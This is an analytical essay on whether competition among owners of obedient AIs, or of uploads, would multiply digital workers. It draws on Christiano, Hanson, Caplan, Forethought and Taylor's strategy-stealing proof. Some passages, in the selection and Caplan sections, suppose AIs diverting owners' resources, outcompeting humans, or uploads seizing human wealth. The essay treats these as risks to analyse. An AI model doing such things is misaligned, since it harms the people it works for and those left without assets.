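# Would competition among people with obedient AIs fill the world with digital minds?

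## Who directs the AIs, and what could reward expansion

Research on AI safety has mostly dealt with systems that might act against the people who run them. A smaller literature in economics, philosophy and AI research covers what could go wrong even if every AI did what its owner wanted, when there are many rival owners. Some owners would spend their earnings on more AI workers, which are cheap to copy because they are software, while others would spend more on people. If the wealth of the owners who copy AIs kept growing faster, most of the world's resources could end up supporting vast digital populations.

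Suppose two owners, Ruth and Karl, each start with 100 units of wealth, run the same equally obedient AI workers and earn 10 per cent a year. Ruth reinvests 30 per cent of her earnings in the business and spends the rest on her family, her town and a clinic. Karl reinvests 90 per cent, all of it in more copies of the AIs. After fifty years Ruth has about 438 units and Karl about 7,400, so her share of their joint wealth has fallen from half to less than 6 per cent. The numbers are invented, and no real economy would hold its rate of return steady for fifty years while one owner's fleet grew seventyfold. But the example raises the questions of whether a strategy like Karl's would come to control most resources and, if it did, what the AIs' obedience would have protected.

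### What an obedient AI can and cannot do

An AI's *principal* is the person, company or state whose wishes it carries out. Ruth and Karl are both principals. The usual definition of obedience comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), who wrote in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this *intent alignment*. The longer name is useful because people also use "alignment" for more ambitious goals, such as making AIs act morally.

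Christiano's definition of alignment covers an AI's motives but not its competence. He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but can still misread an instruction or miss a side effect. An AI that buys apples because it thinks its principal likes them is still aligned with her, even if she prefers oranges. An aligned AI would also try to find out what its principal wants, and would weigh how much a question would annoy her against how much the answer matters.

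An intent-aligned AI, almost by definition, cannot divert its principal's resources on its own initiative. If Ruth wants a tenth of her income to go to the clinic and her AI quietly buys servers with it, the AI is trying to do something she does not want, so it is not intent-aligned. An intent-aligned AI can still lose her money through ignorance. It might even, as Christiano allows, build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, which seems to me the most serious way for the assumption of obedience to fail from within. But if the assumption holds, every large shift of resources has to start with some principal's decision or neglect.

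Christiano's definition of alignment leaves those decisions open. It covers only the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, which he separates from the problem of working out which thing is right. Ruth's AI will fund the clinic and Karl's will order another thousand copies, and the two AIs are equally aligned. A good AI adviser might well warn Ruth that Karl is outgrowing her, but she would decide how to respond.

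Ruth might tell her AI to do whatever it takes to keep up with Karl, and then stop checking. It is hard to say whether an AI with such a vague mandate is still doing what its principal wants. Christiano concedes that "what H wants" is an even more troublesome phrase than "trying". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes people voluntarily handing influence to more competent AI systems a little at a time, until these steps together have eroded human control.

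A *digital worker* is one running copy of an AI, or of an upload (a computer emulation of a particular human brain), that does paid or useful work. A *digital mind* is a digital system with a welfare of its own, so that its life can go well or badly for it. Karl could own a billion digital workers and no digital minds, in which case his copies would crowd out people without anyone new being there to benefit or suffer. His billion workers could also all be digital minds.

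### Labour, values and the things valued

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. In his example, a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard provides the labour, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. The distinction is easy to miss because one person often fills all three roles, since people mostly work at their own direction and for their own good.

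Carlsmith expects that, at the limit of what technology allows, biological human labour will be far less efficient than the alternatives for almost every task. But he denies that human values must lose out as well. One could imagine everyone having an AI assistant that protects them and earns money for them to spend on whatever they care about. Human values would then still direct everything, even though no human did competitive work. However, he calls this picture strange and doubts that real cases divide so cleanly into a set of values and a separate engine that serves them.

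I think the distinction is sound enough for present purposes, but "human values still direct everything" is less reassuring than it sounds. Nearly every adult can supply labour, while only people who own AIs, or have some political claim on what AIs produce, get to direct them. Someone with no savings who loses her job to a digital worker gains nothing from its obedience to a human owner. So obedience protects principals from their own AIs but not from each other, and it does nothing for people who are not principals.

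The distinction also shows that digital minds could multiply by two routes. Karl may value only growth, in which case his copies are labour, and if they are also minds, that is a by-product. Another owner may want more minds for their own sake. At the extreme, one being can again fill all three of Carlsmith's roles. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in its essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). It describes a scenario in which Stalin, in the 1950s, uploads his mind or trains an AI to imitate him closely, then staffs the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The workers, the director and much of what the director values would then all be Stalin or his copies.

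### What selection needs

Karl's strategy can spread without anyone planning it. The general idea is selection, which biologists worked out for organisms and economists borrowed for firms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's three principles of 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness passes from parents to offspring. Applied to principals, the three principles are that owners follow different strategies, that some strategies make wealth or power grow faster, and that owners (or their successors) tend to keep their strategy. *Selection among principals* is the process by which those who follow the faster strategies come to hold a growing share of wealth or power.

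The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed treating the economy this way to avoid assuming that anyone maximises profit or sees far ahead. He compared firms with plants that grow towards the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, which requires no motive. He named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) opens with his remark that it makes no difference what reasoning or motive produced a firm's profit. On this view, an owner who makes copies out of vanity expands just as fast as one who makes the same copies after careful study.

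Imitation gives selection a second way to work. Karl can outgrow Ruth, or Ruth can look at Karl's accounts and copy him. If she copies him, the clinic closes even if her share of wealth never falls.

Faster reproduction can be an advantage by itself. The encyclopedia describes a case from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which two variants leave the same average number of offspring, but one spreads because it reproduces twice as fast. The same goes for copies of AIs. If Karl and Ruth both double their fleets at every round of investment, but Karl completes two rounds in the time Ruth needs for one, he will pull far ahead. After ten of Ruth's rounds, she has about a thousand copies for each one she began with, and Karl has about a million for each of his.

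The weak point in the analogy has been inheritance. The philosopher Samir Okasha points out that selection produces change only if the parents with the most offspring also have offspring that resemble them. Rich human families often fail this test because the grandchildren spend what the founder saved, or the money passes to people with other plans. If Karl's heirs sell the fleet and build clinics, his fifty years of expansion will only have delayed that spending.

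Obedient AI could change this. Forethought argues that values have drifted over history partly because people die, cannot fix the values of the next generation, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they are gone. A principal with aligned AI could overcome all three limits. The essay describes a ruling power that aligns an AI with a written constitution, gives it the means of enforcement, stores copies of it in several places, and occasionally reloads the original to check whether its successors have drifted. The example is a dominant state, though the essay allows that single countries could do the same at home. A company or a family trust might manage something similar on a smaller scale. Karl's instruction to keep reinvesting could then outlive him by centuries. So the obedience that stops an AI from taking resources for itself may also let an owner's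 strategy persist long enough for selection to act on it. Ruth could keep her clinic running in perpetuity by the same means, but this would only make the difference between her and Karl permanent.

Even so, selection does not always end with one type owning everything. Some types spread while they are rare but lose their advantage once they are common, so the population settles at a mixture. Copying could work this way if each additional digital worker earned less than the one before. Markets are also unreliable selectors. Economists have most closely studied whether markets transfer wealth to the investors with the most accurate beliefs, and *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) reports that they do in some economies but not in others. The result can fail when consumption grows too quickly, which might well happen in an economy of self-copying workers.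 This research is about beliefs and does not carry over directly to Karl's taste for expansion, but it is a good reason to ask for a worked model before accepting any claim that the market rewards a particular trait.

Selection could also act on the AIs themselves, and many of the better-known warnings are about that. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) discusses the worry that fast-replicating AIs could end in Malthusian competition, where their numbers grow until each has barely enough to live on. One source of that worry is *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) contains a formal version, in which AIs hold their own resources and an AI's degree of alignment is the weight it puts on human welfare. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, and at least one of them puts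 little enough weight on human welfare, the human share falls to or below a low threshold in finite time. Competition can also help people in this model, because the human share rises, up to a limit, when AIs compete for something that humans supply.

Intent alignment rules out this model's starting assumption, because an obedient AI keeps nothing for itself. But the logic looks much the same if owners take the place of the AIs, because an owner who gives less away has more left to invest in growth. Everyone else would then depend on the owners' generosity rather than the AIs', which is more familiar but not obviously safer.

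### A smaller share of a larger total

Ruth's share fell from a half to under 6 per cent while her wealth more than quadrupled. Whether this is a loss depends on what she wants. If she wants a good life for the people around her, she can buy over four times as much for them as before. If she cares about how the world as a whole uses its resources, she has lost most of her influence over that.

If the supply of something is fixed, a person whose share of it falls also gets less of it. Suppose Ruth and Karl each spend the same fraction of their wealth bidding for a fixed stock of land. At the start she gets half of it. After fifty years she gets about one eighteenth, however many manufactured goods she has. The amount of energy and raw materials she gets could also shrink if supply lags far behind growth in the number of copies, and then the people Ruth supports would be competing with Karl's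 servers for electricity. People with no assets would be affected sooner, since their rents rise and their income doesn't.

Two rivals in an arms race can also each keep exactly half of a total that shrinks because both are spending it on weapons. Ruth and Karl could agree to stop an arms race, since both lose by it. They have no such common interest in stopping Karl's expansion, because he gives up nothing he wants by expanding. Ruth could instead expand now, as Karl does, and spend on people later. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" concerns how far that works.

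### What expansion brings

How much Ruth should worry depends on what Karl gets from his copies. They could win him territory, meaning any resources that nobody yet owns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that very fast industrial growth could make new resources valuable and reward whoever is most willing to seize them first. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* says that resources in the solar system might supply a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, enough for one country or company to outgrow and dominate the others without any military action. Ruth can no longer claim what Karl has claimed, so his gains reduce the amount she can have as well as her share.

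The copies could also bring power over other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that companies building AI already have reason to resist some regulation to protect future profits, and that states compete over AI for economic and strategic advantage. It expects growing incentives to use influence in one sphere to gain influence in another. If so, Karl could use his wealth to influence the rules, including any that would tax his copies or limit their number. A small lead in wealth would then be harder to reverse than growth rates alone would make it.

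Profit is the most ordinary reward, and it leaves the most room for everyone to gain, since Karl may profit by selling Ruth things she wants. It also depends most on the details, because a copy is worth making only while it earns more than it costs to run, and each new copy competes for work with existing copies and with every human in the same trade. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out how this competition would affect wages in an economy of uploads.

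## Hanson's upload economy: workers who can be copied

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined that engineers learn to emulate human brains before they learn to write a human-level AI from scratch. They would scan a person's brain, model its cells and synapses, and run the model on a computer, much as a programmer can move old software to a new machine without understanding how it works. Nobody owns the uploads. They earn wages, pay for their own hardware, borrow money and decide whether to make copies. A copy needs no childhood or training, so if somebody pays, the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories can build computers for them.

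Hanson thought brain emulation would probably come first, but AI research has since advanced much further. Most of his argument still applies to AIs because it depends on how cheaply workers can be copied.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and does not much care whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with nothing but her skills. Hanson supposes she would agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, meaning that its wages, plus interest on any money it started with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages were well above that minimum, she would agree even if the copy had to borrow the money for its own brain and body.

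Her feelings about having copies around raise or lower the threshold, since she might enjoy their company but would dislike competing with them for work. There is still some expected income above which she will make another copy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $100 an hour and an uploaded lawyer would accept a copy's life at $10 an hour, including loan repayments. She copies herself, and her copies do the same. As more lawyers bid for the same contracts, the wage falls, and she stops only when it nears $10. If a second uploaded lawyer would accept $6, he keeps copying himself, and his copies take her copies' clients. Hanson concludes that the wage should quickly fall to near the lowest that any one such lawyer will accept. By then there are more lawyers than ever, many of the original ones have lost their work, and a large fraction of those still practising are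 copies of one person.

This works even if most uploads refuse to copy themselves. A few willing ones are enough, as long as there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. It also works in trades where no upload is trained. If the wage covers the cost of learning the job and someone will lend the money, copies will learn it.

Hanson admits several things that would slow the process down. Many copies of one mind may think too much alike for creative work, though a law firm's clients might well prefer a standard product. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so he expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. Labour markets also take time to absorb newcomers, because people learn most jobs by working beside others. A trade in which variety matters a lot could take a long time to change, but delay alone would not restore the old wage.

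### Why the keenest copier loses

Wages could stop falling because uploads decide that another copy is not worth making at such low pay, or because a copy could no longer cover its own costs. Hanson thinks uploads' reluctance to copy themselves would fade, even though few people today would choose to multiply at the edge of subsistence. The uploads who copy themselves at low wages would be capable people who "value life even when life is hard", and they would make up a growing share of the population. Their copies would share that outlook almost exactly, whereas human parents pass on their values much less reliably.

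Lenders would speed this up. An investor who finances a copy wants the loan repaid, and the safest borrower is a capable person who is content with very little. Investors with foresight would look for such people early. This would shift the population toward such people, even if the investors had no opinion about what kind of people should exist.

Hanson expects upload lineages that copy themselves too eagerly to be more numerous in the short term but to lose out in the long term, in both wealth and population. Uploads have to buy their copies, so a lineage that spends money on copies that do not pay for themselves has less to spend later. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. The eager one earns 5 per cent a year because it keeps making copies that barely find work, while the careful one earns 10 per cent by dividing its money between copies, new skills and rest. After fifty years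 the careful lineage has about ten times as much wealth, which it can then spend on copies. Lineages that are too reluctant to copy themselves also lose out, because they pass up investments that would have paid.

So selection in this story favours the lineages that earn the highest long-run return on everything they own. Uploads would not become as poor as possible, because a rested or better-trained worker may earn more than two exhausted ones. They would still give up any pleasure that did not earn back its cost through higher productivity. Hanson also expects them to lose much of the fear of death that makes people decline good gambles. The lineages that come to dominate will make a copy that has a small chance of earning a fortune, even if it will probably go broke and lose its hardware, and they will think of its end as a few forgotten hours. Raising new children would rarely be worth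 the cost.

Blume and Easley reached a compatible result about investors. As Hanson summarises it in *Evolved Preferences* (1997), selection by asexual reproduction, which is what copying amounts to, favours investors who are extremely patient and somewhat averse to risk. The result does not involve a preference for large numbers.

### From wages to running costs

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a formula for how low wages would fall. The wage for a type of job would fall to the sum of three costs: renting and running the hardware for one upload, training an upload for that job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the work. If it costs $1 million to train a good tax accountant, a thousand copies must each recover $1,000, but a million copies must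 each recover only $1. In a big enough market, the training cost per worker is almost nothing, and the wage is little more than the cost of the hardware.

The third part of the formula is about competition, which Hanson expects to be strong for most jobs. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length version of the scenario ("em" is his short name for an upload), Hanson (2016) estimates that once a thousand scanned humans are competing for jobs, and engineers have a thousand useful ways of adjusting them, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. The premium for talent mostly disappears, because the most gifted lawyer is as easy to copy as anyone else. In a passage that Caplan quotes in an Econlib review, Hanson adds that employers would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

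The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". In a 2006 debate, the two disagreed about how much redistribution the scenario calls for. Hanson also clarified that he had argued uploads would cost much less than people, not that they would be more capable. He added that the scenario is consistent with capital having few owners or many, because competition for jobs sets the wage no matter who owns the hardware.

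Hanson had by then built a formal model of the transition, which covers any machine that can replace a human worker, including AI. In the simplest version of the model, which Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, set out in 2001, total output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Labour is the sum of human workers and machine workers, so the two are perfect substitutes, while ordinary computers make both more productive.

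At first machine workers are too expensive to build. Computers get cheaper, the economy grows, and human wages rise in step with output per person, which matches experience so far. Eventually computers are cheap enough that investors start to build machine workers, dividing their money so that a dollar earns as much spent on a machine worker as on an ordinary computer. From then on, the wage for labour equals what a computer must earn to be worth buying, which falls as computers get cheaper. If investors want 5 per cent a year and computer prices halve every two years, a $10,000 machine worker has to earn about $4,000 in a year to cover the interest and its loss of value. Two years later the same worker costs $5,000 and has to earn only about $2,000, so no employer would pay a human more than that for identical work.

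Hanson put cautious figures into the model, with exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers. Without machine workers, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles in about 16 years. With them, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles in about 18 months. Over six years, output would grow roughly sixteenfold while the wage fell to an eighth of its starting level. The number of workers would double about every ten months, faster than output, so the average worker would produce and consume less and less.

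In more realistic versions of the model, computers take over a range of jobs one after another as they get cheaper, instead of in one sudden switch. Each job a computer does raises the value of the jobs that humans still do, so wages can rise for a long time before they drop. The drop could still be abrupt. If humans' advantage over computers is three times as large three-quarters of the way along the range as it is one-quarter of the way along, machines could go from doing a quarter of the jobs to doing three-quarters in four years.

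The assumption that matters most for humans is that no job is reserved for them. If customers insist on real people for some services, and human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05 in the production function, the economy still doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it. People who own a fixed share of the capital do well either way, since their incomes grow with the economy even if their wages vanish.

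Growth of 45 per cent is far outside historical experience. To make it seem more plausible, Hanson cited his own projection from past growth, which had the economy starting to double every one or two years around 2025, with large uncertainty. That date has passed without such a change. This weakens the supporting argument more than it weakens the model, which sets no date.

### Malthus, and the selection of preferences

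Economies in which the number of workers grows until wages reach a floor existed long before computers. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark reduces Thomas Malthus's 1798 theory to three assumptions: birth rates rise as living standards rise, death rates fall as living standards rise, and living standards fall as the population grows, because more people share a fixed amount of land. When incomes are high, births exceed deaths, so the population grows and incomes fall. When incomes are too low, the reverse happens. The economy settles at the income where births equal deaths, which economists call the subsistence income.

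Better technology raises this income only temporarily. A new plough raises incomes, so more children survive, and the larger population brings income per person back down. Clark estimates that world population grew from about 100,000 in 130,000 BC to 770 million in 1800 with an average of only 2.005 surviving children per woman.

Subsistence income in this sense can be well above what a worker needs to survive. The English population was stable around both 1400 and 1650, so incomes were at subsistence in both periods. An unskilled farm labourer earned enough to buy eighteen pounds of wheat a day in 1400 and nine in 1650. Two pounds would have kept him fit for work. The subsistence level depended on customs about marriage and children and on how many people died of disease, and societies with fewer births were richer.

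An upload's wage depends less on custom and more on hardware. An upload is created when someone buys a computer to run it, and it dies or goes into storage when nobody will pay to keep it running. The lowest wage it can work for is therefore its running cost plus whatever its lineage insists on, and selection works against lineages that demand a lot. A medieval labourer's need for wheat was roughly constant, but the cost of running a given upload falls whenever computers improve. Better technology in Hanson's economy therefore both adds workers and lowers their pay, possibly to well below what a human needs to stay alive.

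Hanson took the idea that selection would also shape people's preferences from the economists Ingemar Hansson (a different person, with a double "s") and Stuart. Their 1990 paper, *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, models a population whose size depends on its resources and whose preferences pass from one generation to the next. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that lead to the most surviving descendants given the resources available, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People in the model also save as if they cared about every future generation as much as their own.

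Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that this means following what economists call the golden rule, the saving rate that gives the highest steady consumption across generations. Rich Western countries save well below that rate, so something in the model is missing or has not had time to work.

Two of Hansson and Stuart's assumptions look doubtful for humans. Collins (2011), in *Consumption and fitness*, points out that they equate consumption with reproductive success and assume nobody will steal what a family saves. People in developed countries consume far more than they need to raise as many children as they could. The first assumption is much closer to the truth for uploads, because a lineage can buy new members for the price of the hardware. The second might be less safe for uploads, since Hanson worries a good deal about thieves who steal and copy minds.

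### But rich countries had fewer children

The last two centuries seem to refute all this. Incomes rose enormously, and people responded by having smaller families. If humans stopped behaving as Malthus predicted once they grew richer, it is not obvious why uploads or their backers would follow his prediction.

Hanson argued in 1994 that the low birth rates of countries such as those in Europe are a "temporary aberration". He thought our tastes for comfort, leisure and friendship promoted growth in our ancestors' environments, but the environment has changed faster than those tastes could. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century, as the kind of minority that might eventually dominate. But people reproduce so slowly, relative to how quickly the economy changes, that other changes could overtake selection on humans.

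The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar reply in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, which hardly any men do. Biology also limits population growth, since a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes around fifteen years to mature. People's restraint and this biological limit have allowed the economy to grow faster than the population, as it must for average income to rise. Copies take no time to mature, and a population of uploads could double in days. Bostrom adds that a government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

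Some evidence suggests that human tastes have not yet adapted to leaving the most descendants. In *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, Collins, Baer and Weber (2016) doubt the rival idea that having a few well-educated children leaves more descendants in the long run, because in developed countries the children of large families tend to have large families themselves, and a study of men's choices found that the men were not maximising their number of grandchildren.

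It is less clear whether selection will push human birth rates back up. Collins and Page (2018) argue that it will in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. As Hanson reports in Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, world fertility in their model starts rising again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 if family size were not heritable. Hanson also cites other work in which fertility keeps falling to far below replacement. Some models end in a shrinking population even when children take after their parents in family size, depending on the models' structure and starting conditions.

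The reply's claim about speed is close to certain for software. Its claim about preferences is a forecast, but it only has to be right about a few people, because in an upload economy a few willing minds with access to loans could make enough copies of themselves to fill a whole trade.

### Caplan's review

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, accepted this central step but disliked much of the rest. In his review for Econlib, he calls the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans but says it finally works once minds can be copied like software. Most of his complaints are in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a list of ten on Bet On It.

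Caplan thinks Hanson's book rests on an unstated philosophical assumption, that uploads are "just as human as you or me". In a follow-up for Econlib (2016), he estimated that about 2 per cent of the book is about biological humans, and said that an author who was undecided about uploads would have given biological humans half. Hanson calls humans marginal in the new economy. Caplan replies that people who own most of its assets are no more marginal than shareholders in a company whose staff outnumber them. He would describe Hanson's future as very comforting for existing humans. That is right for humans with shares, but Hanson himself says that most people would need assets other than their ability to work, and that those without any might have to rely on charity.

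In his sharpest economic point, Caplan asks why employers who could choose among all human minds would not choose the most robot-like, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Such a workforce would not have the rich social life that fills Hanson's book. Hanson answered, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, that most of his conclusions do not depend much on how docile uploads are. Caplan maintained that at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong. Both could be right, because wages would fall as long as workers accepted low pay, which docile ones would do sooner, while the chapters on love, status and politics depend heavily on what the workers are like.

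Caplan also calls Hanson's estimate that the world economy would double every month his "single craziest claim". Hanson bases the estimate on the time that factories might need to duplicate themselves and on the jumps in growth between past eras. Caplan replies that zoning, regulation, scarce materials and any task that uploads do badly would each slow growth, and he would be amazed if uploads even doubled today's annual growth rate. This objection counts more against Hanson's growth estimate than against his claim about wages, because bottlenecks limit how many workers the economy can use and so lower the value of an extra one.

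Caplan's last objection is that uploads might seize human wealth. Hanson hopes they would respect human property because they rely on the same laws and financial system. But uploads running a thousand times faster than people would live through about a hundred generations in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over the year would be about 40 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what follows the year or two the era might last. Caplan was not satisfied, and in Bet On It's *The Age of Em* he asked where his argument went wrong. He himself avoids its conclusion only because, as he argued earlier, he expects selection for docility to leave uploads harmless.

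### When the owner decides

An obedient AI is the docile worker that Caplan expected employers to look for, except that engineers train it to be docile. Suppose the lawyer is instead a legal AI owned by a company. Nobody needs the AI's consent to copy it, and it has no minimum income of its own. The company will run another copy if the extra work brings in more than the copy costs. The fall in wages no longer depends on finding someone who is willing to live on very little.

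Several other parts of Hanson's story change when the owner changes. The lender now looks at the company's accounts to judge whether its fleet will earn enough to repay the loan. Any selection now acts on the owners' values rather than the workers'. Caplan's worry about theft narrows to the risk that one owner might use his workers to seize another's property.

The growth model hardly changes if machine workers own themselves. Hanson notes that investors need some way to recover what they spend on a machine worker, and that it makes no difference whether a self-owning machine repays a debt or an owner collects its earnings. In both cases the wage falls to the cost of the machine. He told io9 that supply and demand determine the price of labour but not who owns the labourers.

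In 1994 Hanson expected most people in a world of uploads to keep working, at least until wages fell. But he added in passing that owning loyal human-level AIs would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, so there would be "hardly any point in working". That applies only to the owners. Hanson advised people to prepare for uploads or AI by shifting their investments from their own skills to a wide range of assets. People with nothing to invest cannot take this advice. Hanson preferred a tax on copies, with the money going to people who lost out, over a ban on copying.

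An emulated human brain would behave exactly like a person and, Hanson says, would convince many people that it has feelings. For AIs built from scratch, the number of workers is a less reliable estimate of the number of digital minds.

### How many copies would pay

Suppose that N copies of an AI, working together in some market, produce output worth 100√N dollars an hour, and that each copy costs $1 an hour to run. The square root represents diminishing returns, which in Malthus's argument came from limited land. Four times as many copies produce only twice as much.

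| Copies | Output per hour | Running cost per hour | Surplus per hour | Added by the last copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | $100 | $900 | about $5.00 |
| 625 | $2,500 | $625 | $1,875 | about $2.00 |
| 1,600 | $4,000 | $1,600 | $2,400 | about $1.25 |
| 2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | about $1.00 |
| 3,600 | $6,000 | $3,600 | $2,400 | about $0.83 |

An owner who had this market to herself would keep adding copies as long as each one brought in more than a dollar an hour. With N copies, the last one adds about $50 divided by the square root of N, which falls to $1 at 2,500 copies. She would stop there, with a surplus of $2,500 an hour. Stopping at 100 copies would leave her with $900 an hour, but stopping at 1,600, which is 900 fewer than the most profitable number, would cost her only $100 an hour, or 4 per cent of the surplus. Because the surplus is nearly flat around its peak,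 a sole owner who disliked crowding the world with digital workers could run many fewer of them and lose little money.

If many owners hire out copies in the same market, customers will pay for any copy only what the last one adds, since all the copies are alike. When there are only 100 copies, a copy that costs $1 rents for $5, so owners keep adding more until the rent falls to $1, which again happens at 2,500 copies. The owners of the copies then earn nothing above their costs, which include a normal return on their investment. The $2,500 surplus goes to the owners of things that can't be copied, such as land, patents or customer loyalty. Similarly, Hanson remarks in *The Age of Em* that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves.

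If all the owners formed a cartel, they would make the most by stopping at 625 copies. Each copy would then rent for $2, and the owners would together make $625 an hour. But any member could make almost a dollar an hour from each extra copy she ran in secret. Hanson's lawyers were in the same position, so his argument needed only enough of them to make collusion impractical.

Suppose Ruth owns 25 of the 2,500 copies and switches them off because she thinks there are too many. Each was earning just its cost, so she can invest her money elsewhere at the normal return and be no poorer. The rent on the remaining copies rises by about half a cent, which makes it profitable for other owners to add copies until the total is back to 2,500.

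Falling costs do increase the number of copies. If a copy costs 50 cents an hour instead of a dollar, the market has room for 10,000 copies, four times as many. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years. At that rate, the total would grow from 2,500 to about 2.6 million in ten years. Each copy's output would fall to a thirty-second of what it had been, but would still cover the copy's cost. The owners in this example fill the market because they want to make a profit, not because they like large populations or want to outgrow anyone. The same would happen if they were all as public-spirited as Ruth, provided that each of them also wanted to make money.

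The example therefore supports only half of the worry about rivalry. The population of digital workers grows, but owners who hold back do not become poorer than the others, so there is no selection against them. For that to happen, something else would have to make holding back expensive.

One such cause is timing. Early on, when there are 100 copies and each rents for $5 an hour, an owner who runs none gives up $4 an hour on every copy she might have run, while other owners can reinvest that money. If costs fall steadily, rents might never quite fall to match them, so owners who move fast would keep earning something extra. Hanson expected early uploads to gain in a similar way, and suggested that billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job.

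Copies could also win their owner a share of something fixed instead of earning a rent. If the owners divided the output in proportion to the number of copies each one ran, as fishing boats might divide a shoal, a copy would be worth running as long as the average output per copy exceeded $1. Owners would keep copying until there were 10,000 copies, and running costs would use up the entire surplus. If Ruth held back, she would lose her share of the output to Karl.

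Ruth and Karl earned the same return, and she fell so far behind him over their fifty years because she spent more of hers. Neither cause explains that gap. Even if she had refused to own any AIs, she would have kept up with him by investing as much as he did in land and power stations that paid the same return.

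## Christiano's 99 per cent: can a majority match any rival's strategy?

Christiano (2019) made a general version of the point that Ruth could have kept up by investing as Karl did, although he was writing about a contest between people and AIs that do not obey them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he imagined unaligned AIs holding 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans holding the other 99. He hoped that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would then end up, on average, serving things that humans like, because people could do whatever the AIs did to gain ground, and with far more resources.

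The same reasoning is the best argument that owners like Karl would gain no lasting advantage over other owners. Someone who wants to spend on people can first expand exactly as the expansionist does, and spend afterwards. "Stealing" a strategy, a term from the mathematics of games, here means using it too.

### Ninety-nine groups

Christiano relies on a proof by the researcher Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* (2017). In her game, each player chooses an action, and a rule then divides one unit of something among the players. The division can depend on a fact that nobody knows in advance, such as which energy source will turn out to be cheapest. The game is symmetric, meaning that a player's identity doesn't affect their share, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares.

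Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows how everyone else will play. Taylor proves that it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact is. It splits into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing coalition, and each group chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the opposition. Since the rule treats the groups and the opposition alike, all k of them expect equal shares, so the opposition can expect at most 1/k. With k = 100, the coalition splits into ninety-nine groups and the rival can expect no more than 1 per cent.

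Each of the ninety-nine groups needs only as much internal coordination as the rival has, and the groups do not have to coordinate with each other. This matters because a small coalition could probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one could spy on it.

The guarantee is weaker for small majorities. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some games, a coalition of almost two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half the total, so owners with 60 per cent of the world's wealth could count on only 50 per cent. Minorities have no such guarantee. In one of Taylor's examples, the players who pick the most popular number share the prize. If fifty-one players out of a hundred agree on a random number between 1 and 1,000, the other forty-nine each have a one in a thousand chance of matching it, and the majority takes nearly everything. Christiano says a majority can steal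 strategies from a minority, but not the other way around. So owners like Ruth might be safe while they hold 90 per cent of the world's wealth, but if they wait until they hold 40 per cent, it may be too late to start copying their rivals.

A player who knows what a rival does cannot always copy it. Karl may have grown rich by buying the land next to his own port, which does not help Ruth, who has no port. Taylor concludes that a player would have to copy the rival's way of turning circumstances into a plan, but she leaves open how to do that. Christiano imagines an aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find its plan, rather than watching the rival and imitating it.

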